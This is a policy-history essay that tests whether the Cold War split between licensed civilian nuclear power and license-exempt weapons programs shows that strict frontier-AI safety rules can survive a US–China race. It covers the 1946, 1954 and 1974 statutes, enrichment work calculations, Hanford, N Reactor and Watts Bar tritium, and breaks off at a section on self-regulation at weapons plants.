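# Separate civilian and weapons sectors in the Cold War, and whether dual-use AI allows the same

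## The Cold War precedent and the objection to it

During the Cold War, the United States ran two nuclear enterprises. One built warheads in competition with the Soviet Union, and the other generated electricity. After Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, private companies could take part in the civilian enterprise if they held a license, which is a regulator's permission to do something otherwise illegal, subject to safety conditions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued these licenses until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress established in 1974, took over. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Congress handled this by excluding the government's weapons work from the licensing requirements. Government work that a civilian licensing law expressly excludes is called an exempt program.

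Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use. The debate over regulating it is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few American companies train most of them, sell them to businesses and the armed forces, and compete with Chinese developers. Americans disagree about whether their government can impose binding safety rules on these models without losing to China, and some cite the nuclear industry as evidence that it can.

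### The race argument and the nuclear reply

The argument against binding rules is that they slow down whoever obeys them, and China will gain because it will not obey them. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made the same argument. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

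Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that an international agreement would bind only American firms, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would help Chinese firms evade it. Their argument concerns international agreements, not domestic licensing, but a purely American rule would be even more one-sided.

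Some replies do not rely on history. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose view appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Scott Alexander accepts that there is a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules people actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Rohit Krishnan disagrees with him in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* and interprets the figure as an addition to the cost of training a model.

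People who cite the nuclear precedent also accept that there is an AI race, and they point to an earlier one. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic come closest to this argument in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They argue that the 1954 Act put commercial nuclear work under a single federal regulator, and that the United States then led safely in both civilian and military uses of the atom while competing with a hostile great power. For AI, they want clear, centralized rules that encourage commerce, which is quite different from wanting strict rules.

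Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, draw a different conclusion from the same period, that rivalry leaves room for cooperation on safety. Washington and Moscow signed arms control agreements, supported a nonproliferation regime and set up hotlines while competing for nuclear advantage and for reactor sales abroad. The claim at issue here, that strict licensing at home is compatible with an arms race, goes further than either pair of authors.

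### Who compares AI with nuclear technology

The comparison is popular with people who run AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects to check that it is not diverted to weapons, in Senate testimony in May 2023. He has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA too. An essay published by CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, names the AI researchers Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus as further supporters of an IAEA-style body. The essay also names people from the nuclear field, including Ian Stewart, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik, who advised against copying much of nuclear governance.

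*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz groups them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic safety regulation is relatively new and, in her judgment, quite optimistic. It examines the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require a developer to show that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed in advance, much as a reactor operator must.

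She places competition with China mostly elsewhere, under security and strategy. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, is one exception, since it combines domestic regulation of frontier AI with restrictions on countries that stay out. But reactor licensing and racing are studied by largely different groups, and whether strict licensing survives a race is not clearly either group's subject.

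Critics of the analogy tend to start with AI's breadth. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call AI a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, whereas the bomb is the use of nuclear fission that matters most in world politics. They add that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but people smuggle them. They also argue that having any nuclear weapon, even an old one, changes a country's strategic position, while the strategic value of AI increases with its performance.

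The point most relevant to licensing is Klyman and Piliero's (2024) argument in *AI and the A-bomb* that the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programs "has no analogue for AI". A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. No comparable step separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, because the same model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

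The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this makes the nuclear case look more clear-cut than it was. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she observes that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that the thresholds came out of political, legal and technical negotiation. If governments had to negotiate the nuclear line, the lack of an obvious line in AI does not prove that nobody could draw one.

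Hatz answers the critics more generally, arguing that a comparison can be useful where the two cases differ, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The objection to the Cold War precedent, if correct, is a lesson of this kind.

### The objection in five premises

The objection's central distinction comes from Klyman and Piliero, who used it to explain why the spread of AI is harder to stop than the spread of bombs. They did not use it to argue against domestic licensing. The full objection below is a reconstruction that combines their distinction with what others have written about who builds AI. "Race-critical work" here means the activity on which a country's lead over its rival directly depends.

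1. Strict safety rules coexisted with the nuclear arms race.
2. Those rules bound civilian work only.
3. Race-critical work sat in exempt programs, so the rules cost little in the race.
4. In AI, the race-critical asset is the commercial model itself.
5. So the precedent does not show that rivals will tolerate strict AI rules.

The first premise depends on how strict civilian nuclear regulation was. Until 1974 the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and de La Bruyère and Picarsic admire the 1954 framework largely for the commerce it allowed. If licensing was lenient in the 1950s and 1960s and became strict only later, strict rules and the arms race overlapped for less time than the precedent suggests. Records of refused applications, expensive design changes and ordered shutdowns from years when the weapons plants were busy would confirm the premise. It is probably true in some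 form, since the NRC was regulating civilian nuclear power during the arms race from the mid-1970s into the 1980s.

The second premise concerns law and practice, so the text of the statute and evidence of which agency's inspectors visited which sites should settle most of it. The premise would be false if the officials who licensed power reactors also had authority over bomb factories. Röhrlich's point about contested lines is a weaker objection to this premise than to Klyman and Piliero's argument, because a government dividing up its own work can draw the line by who does the work and for whom, even where civilian and military work involve the same physics.

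The argument depends mostly on the third premise, especially the causal claim made by its "so". It is much harder to show that Washington accepted strict civilian rules because weapons work was exempt than to show that the exemption existed. The best evidence for the causal claim would be testimony or internal papers from the time showing that officials accepted civilian licensing because it didn't affect the arsenal. Cases in which safety rules seriously hindered weapons work and officials kept them anyway would count heavily against it. So would evidence that licensing had enough support from other sources, such as public fear of accidents, to be accepted without an exemption.

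The history of the civilian industry fits the premise. In 1973 the AEC projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, but the actual share settled at about 20 percent. Regulation was only one reason for the shortfall, but whatever the causes, the shortfall did not stop the country from building warheads.

More telling evidence comes from the last two years, when civilian reactors became an input to the AI race. AI companies need electricity for data centers and say they need it urgently. According to AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), these claims of urgency have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider settled safety principles. These include the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of harm, and the rule that operators keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. In 2025, the White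 House used executive orders to bring the NRC's rulemaking under the Office of Management and Budget and to demand shorter licensing timelines, as AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes.

As the third premise would predict, the rules came under attack once people believed they were a hindrance in a contest with a rival. But this is a single case, and AI Now is a critic of both the AI industry and these changes. Some supporters of faster reactor licensing also wanted it long before AI needed the power.

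Much of the published evidence supports the fourth premise. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments developed nuclear weapons and kept them under tight guard, while private firms drive AI and the American military now depends far more on civilian innovation than it once did. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. Nur Laiq, in *Want AI Regulation?*, likens today's AI race to a hypothetical Cold War in which private labs competed to build nuclear weapons.

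Dodge and Hochberg write that the technology for weapons is indistinguishable from the technology for ordinary economic activity. They note that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing this claim. As an example, they cite the AI company Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. A commercial developer had produced an ability that a military would want very much.

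Still, the premise would be wrong if a government trained its own, stronger models in a separate program, and only partly right if military advantage came mainly from something other than having the best model. Horowitz and Kahn raise the second possibility by asking what happens if openly available models, a little behind the leaders, are good enough for logistics, maintenance, intelligence and autonomous systems. In that case, a rule that delayed the newest commercial model by some months would do the armed forces little harm. The delay may matter more for offensive hacking, where a small edge in ability can make it possible to break into a target.

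The fifth premise is the conclusion, and no archive can confirm it directly. It follows if the first four hold, because the Cold War case then contains no example of a government accepting strict licensing of what it was racing to build. A single clear example, from nuclear technology or anywhere else, would provide a better precedent, but it would not repair the usual account of the Cold War one.

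### A weak claim and a strong one

The five premises support the weak claim that the nuclear precedent proves less than it seems to. People often go further and conclude that binding AI rules are impossible under rivalry. That stronger claim also requires that any serious rule on frontier models would sacrifice a meaningful part of the lead, and that no government could ever be willing to accept that loss. Alexander's estimate, if it is anywhere near right, undercuts the first condition. McNamara, who is more worried about the loss, thinks overly stringent rules risk stifling innovation and that Washington will find the military advantages of primacy hard to give up. But governments sometimes resist such temptations, so his view doesn't establish the second condition.

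The Cold War is a problem for the strong claim. The arms control agreements that Brundage and Werner cite limited weapons, which were critical to the race. Dodge and Hochberg answer that the Soviets had an extremely poor record of compliance, and McNamara notes that several of the major treaties have since collapsed. Even so, the two rivals did accept binding limits, though they accepted them together, which differs from one country restraining its own companies while the other carries on.

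The same difference appears in the current American debate. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, said in November 2026 that the outcome would be "obvious" if American companies adopted guardrails and China did not, as CBS News reported in *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. He still wants Congress to act, thinks the country can stay competitive under rules, and calls for pressure on China to accept them too. Laiq puts a deal with China first and regulation second. Both positions are compatible with the weak claim but do not amount to the strong one.

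Binding rules on AI have appeared during the rivalry. McNamara describes the Biden administration's measures of October 2023, which subjected AI companies to new safety assessments, as the first legally binding American safety regulations for AI. China also has a regulatory framework, which prioritizes algorithm safety and the interests of the Communist Party. The Trump administration revoked the American measures in January 2025, and Dodge and Hochberg describe its removal of the previous administration's regulatory architecture as a choice in favor of speed. This episode is evidence against the claim that such rules are impossible, but it also suggests that they may not last.

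*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that members of both parties in Congress back bills that would require developers of the most advanced models to adopt a risk-management framework. *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Such a law would restrain the commercial model directly. President Trump opposes guardrails because he wants to win the race with China, and with different parties controlling Congress and the White House, Crowell & Moring's lawyers consider the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

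## How civilian and weapons nuclear work were kept apart

The objection's second premise is that civilian safety rules bound only civilian work. Whether that is true depends mostly on three laws that Congress passed in 1946, 1954 and 1974. Together they produced a sector separation, meaning an arrangement that puts civilian and military work on a technology under different organizations and different rules. Congress wrote the different rules in 1954 but did not create the different organizations until 1974, so for twenty years one agency both built nuclear weapons and licensed nuclear power stations.

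### From state monopoly to private reactors

At first the United States had no private nuclear industry to separate from weapons work. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the sole owner of plants for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The only exception was for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC also owned the material itself. A company that lawfully made some in a privately financed experiment had to give up title to it in return for compensation, but could keep possession with the AEC's permission.

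Private companies still ran the big plants as contractors. Congress required their contracts to make them report to the AEC, accept frequent inspections by its employees and obey its safety and security regulations. After the government's monopoly ended and private reactors came under licenses, it continued to supervise contractors this way at the weapons plants it owned.

The Cold War led to both the monopoly and its end. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's own account, reports that energy forecasts in the early 1950s showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Officials worried instead that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries in need of electricity would gravitate toward the Soviet Union if it won.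 In 1956 two Democrats in Congress, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, tried to pass a bill requiring the AEC to build six pilot plants of different designs. Supporters thought the United States was falling behind both Britain and the Soviet Union, but the bill narrowly failed.

Officials believed they were racing in civilian reactors as well as warheads, but they still required licenses for those reactors. This slightly supports the people who cite the precedent. The support is limited because the prize in the reactor race was prestige and influence abroad rather than survival, and because the same sense of urgency made the AEC wary of demanding too much from the companies it licensed.

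### The licenses and the exclusions

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* put licensing and military work in separate chapters. Section 101, in the licensing chapter, makes it illegal to build, own or use a "production facility" or a "utilization facility" without a license. A production facility makes plutonium or enriched uranium in significant amounts, and a utilization facility, usually a reactor, uses them. Section 101 exempts whatever section 91, in the military chapter, allows.

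Section 103 provides for commercial licenses. Section 104 covers medical therapy and research, but the AEC also used it to license early power stations, on the theory that they were still demonstrating the technology. Congress told the AEC to regulate section 104 licensees as little as its duties allowed. New power stations moved to section 103 after an amendment in December 1970. The American stockpile had peaked in 1967, at about 31,000 warheads, so most of the buildup took place while power stations were licensed under the lighter rules. This weakens the first premise, that strict rules coexisted with the arms race, for the 1950s and 1960s.

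Section 91 authorizes the AEC to do weapons research, and to make weapons only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The President can direct the AEC to deliver nuclear material or finished weapons to the Department of Defense, and can authorize the department to build or acquire reactors for military purposes. Congress did not let the department produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, apart from what its reactors made incidentally, so production for the arsenal stayed with the AEC.

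The exemption itself is in section 110, which has two parts:

- Nobody needs a license to process plutonium or enriched uranium, or to build or run a facility, "under contract with and for the account of the Commission".
- The Department of Defense needs no license to make or acquire a reactor authorized under section 91, and neither it nor its contractors need one to use it.

The U.S. Code's *Exclusions from license requirement* (2018) dates the exemption to August 30, 1954, the day Congress enacted the Act. The exemption was therefore part of the original law, not a later response to licenses interfering with bomb production. This timing is consistent with lawmakers having accepted civilian licensing on the condition that it not affect the arsenal.

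In 1954 the AEC already owned the weapons plants and was going to be the licensing authority, so requiring licenses for the plants would have meant requiring the AEC to license itself. Section 110, which exempted them, would probably have looked much the same even if nobody had worried about how safety rules would affect the arms race. Its existence is therefore weak evidence for the third premise's claim that the exemption made strict rules tolerable.

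The first part of section 110 also doesn't mention weapons. The exemption depends on who the work is for, so a peaceful experiment at an AEC laboratory was as exempt as a bomb factory. In 1954 Congress separated the government's work from everyone else's. This was close to separating military from civilian work, because the government had a monopoly on weapons and private companies increasingly built the power stations.

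### The split of 1974

Walker and Wellock judge that the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, promotion of nuclear power and safety regulation were incompatible within one agency. The commission put its military and promotional duties first, and the public gradually lost confidence in its safety work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and weapons work to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The Department of Energy took over the latter's functions in 1977.

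A separate regulator could have licensed the weapons plants without having to license itself, but Congress kept the exemption. This is better evidence for the third premise than the 1954 text, because Congress now had a real choice about whether to leave the plants out. The decision doesn't show Congress's motive, however. Lawmakers may have wanted to protect the pace of weapons production or the secrecy of the plants, or to settle the quarrel over commercial reactors without starting another.

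They made a few exceptions. The U.S. Code's *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities* lists the government facilities that the NRC may license despite section 110's exclusion of contract work:

- demonstration reactors, including breeders (which make more fuel than they burn), if they supply a utility's grid or otherwise serve to show that the design suits commercial use, except for non-breeder demonstration reactors that already existed when the law took effect;
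- facilities used primarily to receive and store high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities;
- facilities for long-term storage of the government's own high-level waste, outside research and development;
- plants that make mixed plutonium-uranium fuel for licensed commercial reactors under contract to the Department of Energy.

Most items on the list cover cases where the government acts like the nuclear industry, or on its behalf, and so needs a license from the industry's regulator. Long-term storage of government waste is an exception, because much of that waste came from making plutonium for bombs. A reactor that made the plutonium needed no license, but a facility authorized for long-term storage of the resulting waste would need one.

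The NRC's *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* (10 CFR 50.11) implements the statute by specifying which contractors need no license. A company working directly for the Department of Energy needs no license to run a reactor or process nuclear material on a site that the government owns or controls. It also needs none to work on atomic weapons and their components, or to run a reactor in a government-owned vessel. Other contractors and subcontractors can be exempt too, but only if the NRC finds that the law allows it and that the contract gives adequate assurance that the work will not pose undue risk to the public.

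### A power station that needed a license

For example, the private utility Commonwealth Edison opened the Dresden reactor in Illinois in 1960 to sell electricity. No exclusion applied, so section 101 made it illegal to build or run the reactor without a license.

Licensing took two steps. The utility first applied for a construction permit, describing the site, construction specifications, plan of operation and safety features. The AEC's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, each reviewed the application and sent recommendations to the commissioners, who decided whether to grant it. Walker and Wellock explain that the AEC did not require final technical data at this stage, only "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". After construction,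 the AEC checked that the plant fully met its safety requirements and only then allowed the utility to load fuel.

The license also came with continuing duties. Under the 1954 Act, a commercial licensee must be equipped to follow the regulator's safety standards and must provide technical information on request. The people who operate the reactor's controls need individual licenses. The station's license lasts up to forty years before renewal, and no foreign-controlled company can hold one. Since 1980, each power-reactor license has had to require immediate notice of any accident that could release radioactive material above the limits for normal operation.

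Possessing the fuel also requires a license, with terms that prevent the user from building a weapon. The U.S. Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014) records the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of August 1964, which ended the government's title to all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. Until then, the agency that made the bombs also owned the fuel that utilities used. Some utilities kept leasing fuel into the early 1970s.

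These demands were real, but their weight depended on the AEC's judgment. Reactor technology was changing too quickly for universal standards, so the staff decided case by case. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock describe his view as common among AEC officials. The advisory committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that finding a hazard acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

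That judgment soon came under attack. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie in Michigan. The AEC granted the construction permit despite the outside experts' reservations, and this started a bitter dispute with its oversight committee in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Licenses in this period were mandatory, but an ambitious project could get one while important safety questions were still open.

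Libby and his colleagues worried that strict rules would hold back a new industry. They did not need to worry about the effect on warheads, because licensing did not cover weapons. This fits the third premise, but it also shows that exempting weapons did not make officials comfortable with strict civilian rules. They resisted such rules for commercial reasons, and the fear of falling behind other countries in civilian power strengthened their resistance.

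### A plutonium reactor and a submarine that did not

At Hanford, in Washington State, the government had nine reactors that made plutonium for weapons. General Electric ran the site for the AEC in the 1950s. Like power reactors, the Hanford reactors sustained a chain reaction in uranium and produced heat and plutonium. But the AEC owned these production facilities and a contractor operated them for its account, so section 110 excluded them from licensing. After 1974 they were not on the list of government facilities that the NRC could license, and section 50.11 exempted contractors' work for the Department of Energy on government sites.

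Nobody at Hanford therefore needed a construction permit or an operating license. The operator's safety duties came from its contract with the AEC, which both needed the plutonium and set the safety requirements for producing it. Congress carried the 1946 provisions into the new Act almost unchanged, so contractors producing plutonium still had to make reports, submit to AEC inspection and comply with AEC safety regulations.

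The law treated submarine reactors differently. A submarine reactor makes steam for propulsion and counts as a utilization facility, which would normally need a license. Section 91 lets the President authorize the Department of Defense to acquire one for military purposes, and section 110 then exempts its acquisition and use from licensing. The Navy also tested prototype reactors on land at a government-owned site in Idaho. The exclusion for government contracts covered contractors who ran these prototypes for the AEC or its successors.

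The second premise holds for the weapons factories, the plutonium reactors and the ships, but not for the Navy's fuel suppliers. Private companies made reactor fuel for warships at their own plants in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, from uranium enriched well beyond civilian grades. The AEC and later the NRC licensed those plants, and civilian safety rules applied to them even though the customer was the Navy and some of the submarines carried nuclear missiles. The companies kept the fleet supplied under these rules during the arms race.

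### The distance between reactor fuel and bomb material

The statutes could separate civilian from weapons work by owner and purpose, but the material itself provided a much less clear dividing line. Natural uranium is about 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A typical American power reactor uses uranium enriched to around 4 percent, and bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. Most of the effort of enriching natural uranium to 90 percent comes early, so reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than the difference in percentages makes it seem.

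Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. An enrichment plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and divides it into *P* kilograms of product, richer in uranium-235, and *T* kilograms of tails, the depleted remainder. If the concentrations are x_F, x_P and x_T, then conserving the uranium-235 fixes the amount of feed:

F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T), and T = F − P

The work is the gain in "value" from input to output:

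Work = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Physicists chose the function V so that the number of separative work units depends only on the amounts and concentrations involved. A gaseous diffusion plant and a centrifuge plant therefore need the same number of units for the same enrichment job, although the diffusion plant uses far more electricity per unit.

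Producing 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes (0.900 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the formula gives about 193 separative work units.

Enriching uranium to 4 percent takes about 5.3 units of work per kilogram, and making one kilogram of bomb-grade uranium requires about 24 kilograms of that material. Reaching 4 percent therefore takes about 128 units, or two thirds of the total work needed for the bomb-grade kilogram. The next table repeats the calculation for 20 percent, the level at which uranium counts as "highly enriched" under American law.

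| Uranium-235 content | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far (units) | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% (power reactor) | 24 | 128 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 90% (weapons) | 1 | 193 | 100% |

The pattern arises because enrichment is mostly the removal of uranium-238, as the kilograms column shows. By the time the uranium reaches 4 percent, the plant has already set aside 194 of the original 218 kilograms, so it does the rest of the work on much less material. A plant starting from 4 percent fuel can reduce the remaining work further by using more fuel. If it discards tails as rich as natural uranium, it needs about 27 kilograms of fuel instead of 24, but only about 50 further units of work instead of 65.

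The enrichment capacity that fuels one large power reactor could make material for around twenty bombs a year, once its operators had rearranged the equipment for higher enrichment. Such a reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and enriching that much uranium to 4 percent takes about 105,000 separative work units. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing that amount at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,400 units.

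Klyman and Piliero point out that a power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can watch for enrichment beyond reactor grade. But going from reactor grade to bomb grade takes only the last third of the total enrichment work, and the same machines can do it.

Plutonium is similar. Uranium-238 in any reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which weapons designers want. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design. Hanford's operators removed fuel early to keep the plutonium-240 low, while utilities leave it in for years to get more electricity. The difference is largely how long the fuel stays in the reactor, and even plutonium from fuel left in for years can be used in a weapon. In 1962 the AEC exploded a device containing what the U.S. government later described as reactor-grade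 plutonium, supplied by Britain, though it has not published the plutonium's exact composition.

The two uses were therefore physically close, and law and custody kept them apart. The 1954 Act made it a crime for private people to make or possess an atomic weapon, and it required them to have a license for nuclear material. It did much less to restrict the movement of material from civilian plants to the government's arsenal.

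### Where the sectors met

The most common type of American power reactor was first developed for submarines. The Navy, under Hyman Rickover, wanted a compact reactor and chose one cooled by ordinary water under pressure. The submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover's organization then supervised construction of the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which began operating in December 1957. A utility, Duquesne Light, ran the station, but the AEC owned the reactor, so it fell within section 110's exclusion. Its first core included uranium enriched to over 90 percent. American manufacturers went on to sell water-cooled reactors to most of the country's utilities, so the civilian industry used engineering from the military program despite the separate rules.

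The enrichment plants served both sectors. The government built gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio to supply the weapons program. After it stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, it had much spare capacity. In 1969 it began enriching utilities' uranium for a fee, while still producing highly enriched uranium for the Navy. Licensed power stations therefore ran on fuel from plants that were exempt from licensing. The NRC began to oversee the Paducah and Portsmouth plants only in 1997, after the Cold War and after Congress had moved their enrichment business to a government corporation.

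These plants show that the arrangement depended little on separate equipment. The same government plant could supply both a strictly licensed reactor and a submarine that needed no license, because the license requirement applied to the utility's reactor, not to everything upstream of it.

#### Reactors with two products

From the beginning, some people in industry wanted to combine the sectors. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto proposed that private firms build reactors to sell plutonium to the AEC and electricity to the public. The AEC had companies study the idea. The power industry eventually developed differently, but the government kept buying plutonium. Congress made the AEC guarantee a price for plutonium from reactors licensed under section 104 if it was delivered before 1971. The price could not exceed the plutonium's estimated value as reactor fuel, so utilities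 could not earn a premium for making bomb material.

Britain did combine civilian and weapons work at Calder Hall, in Cumberland, which Queen Elizabeth II opened in October 1956. The public knew it as a nuclear power station, but its main purpose in the early years was to make plutonium for British weapons, with electricity as a by-product. When Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites in 1959, it excluded the Atomic Energy Authority, the government body that ran Calder Hall. Calder Hall therefore did not need a licence, even though it supplied the public grid. As in the American law, the rules depended on who owned a reactor rather than on its technology.

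The closest American equivalent was Hanford's N Reactor, which started up at the end of 1963. The older Hanford reactors had discharged their heat into the Columbia River. N Reactor also made plutonium, but the government sold its steam to a consortium of public utilities, which built a generating plant next door and produced electricity from 1966 until the reactor closed in 1987. Section 44 of the 1954 Act lets the government sell energy from its production plants but otherwise bars it from the commercial power business.

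N Reactor supplied a civilian grid for two decades without a civilian license. The government could also switch it between electricity and weapons production without changing its ownership or its licensing exemption. In the 1970s the government ran the reactor on longer fuel cycles, which suited electricity, and in the early 1980s returned it to the shorter ones that yield weapons-grade plutonium.

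#### The ban on using commercial spent fuel

By the early 1980s, the used fuel of commercial power stations held the largest stock of American plutonium outside government hands. The Reagan administration planned to enlarge the arsenal and expected to need more plutonium. In 1981, Energy Secretary James Edwards raised the possibility of extracting it from this fuel.

Nothing in the 1954 Act clearly prevented him from doing this. The Act barred licensees from making bombs, but it did not stop the government from acquiring their plutonium and using it in bombs. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, section 108 also lets the government take back nuclear material from licensees and order their reactors to operate.

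Congress closed the gap late in 1982 with an amendment that became law in January 1983. The amendment, now section 57(e) of the Act, forbids anyone, including federal agencies, from transferring, reprocessing or using plutonium or enriched uranium produced in licensed facilities "for nuclear explosive purposes". It does not prohibit other military uses, such as propulsion.

For most of the Cold War, the United States kept civilian plutonium out of its bombs as a matter of policy and convenience. The government had its own production reactors and little need for anybody else's plutonium. Congress turned the practice into law during an arms buildup, when an administration that wanted more warheads started to look at the civilian stock. Lawmakers chose separation even though it might limit the weapons program. The effect was probably modest, since the Department of Energy could still make plutonium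 at its own reactors.

#### Tritium from Watts Bar

The ban did not cover tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in modern American warheads to increase their explosive yield. Half of any quantity decays in about twelve years, so the government has to keep replacing it. The United States stopped making tritium in 1988, when the last reactor producing it, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, shut down. For some years afterward, the country relied on its stocks and on tritium from dismantled warheads.

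In 1998 the Department of Energy chose to make more tritium at civilian reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility. The Watts Bar power station in Tennessee produces it during normal operation. Operators place rods containing lithium in the reactor alongside the fuel, and neutrons convert some of the lithium into tritium. At the next refueling, the operators remove the rods for shipment to Savannah River, where the government extracts the gas. Watts Bar began irradiating the rods in 2003.

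The legal argument depends on the definition of "special nuclear material", which is what Section 57(e) covers. Congress defined it as plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the regulator formally adds, and tritium is not included. Section 42 allows anyone lawfully using special nuclear material to expose other materials to the resulting radiation. Watts Bar can therefore supply tritium for warheads, although its plutonium remains off limits to the weapons program.

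International agreements were a greater obstacle to combining civilian and weapons work than the American statute was. When the United States exports nuclear material, section 123 of the Act generally requires the recipient to promise not to use it for explosives or any other military purpose. Foreign suppliers want similar promises from the United States. The Department of Energy has therefore held that reactors making tritium for weapons need uranium free of such obligations, which rules out much commercial fuel.

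Unlike the old production reactors, Watts Bar has a full NRC license. Its operator needed the NRC's approval before it could load the lithium rods for tritium production, and got a license amendment in 2002. The rods then released more tritium into the reactor's cooling water than their designers had predicted. For years, the government used far fewer rods than it had planned, to stay within limits on releases.

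Here a civilian safety regime did bind the production of weapons material, and it slowed production down. This shows that the exemption was never technically necessary. It doesn't show what Washington would have accepted in 1960, because it happened after the Cold War, when the stockpile was shrinking and a shortfall was easier to bear. Once the government had given up its own tritium reactors, it accepted a civilian license, and the resulting delays, as a condition of keeping its warheads supplied with tritium.

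## Safety inside the exempt weapons programs

The weapons plants needed no license, and the agency that owned them set their safety rules. Nobody outside the agency had much power to enforce those rules until lawsuits, Congress and criminal investigators intervened in the 1980s. The results of those interventions test the objection's third premise, that civilian rules did little harm to the US position in the arms race because race-critical work was exempt from them. If outside rules would have done little harm to the weapons plants' work too, the exemption explains much less than is needed to support the objection.

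### One agency as producer and inspector

Under self-regulation, an agency sets the safety standards for its own production and checks its own compliance. At a weapons plant, agency headquarters issued safety directives, and the contractor analyzed the hazards of its own operations. A government field office supervised the contractor and approved the analysis, but it was also responsible for the plant's output. In 1987 a National Research Council panel found that the Department of Energy relied almost entirely on its contractors to spot safety problems at its production reactors.

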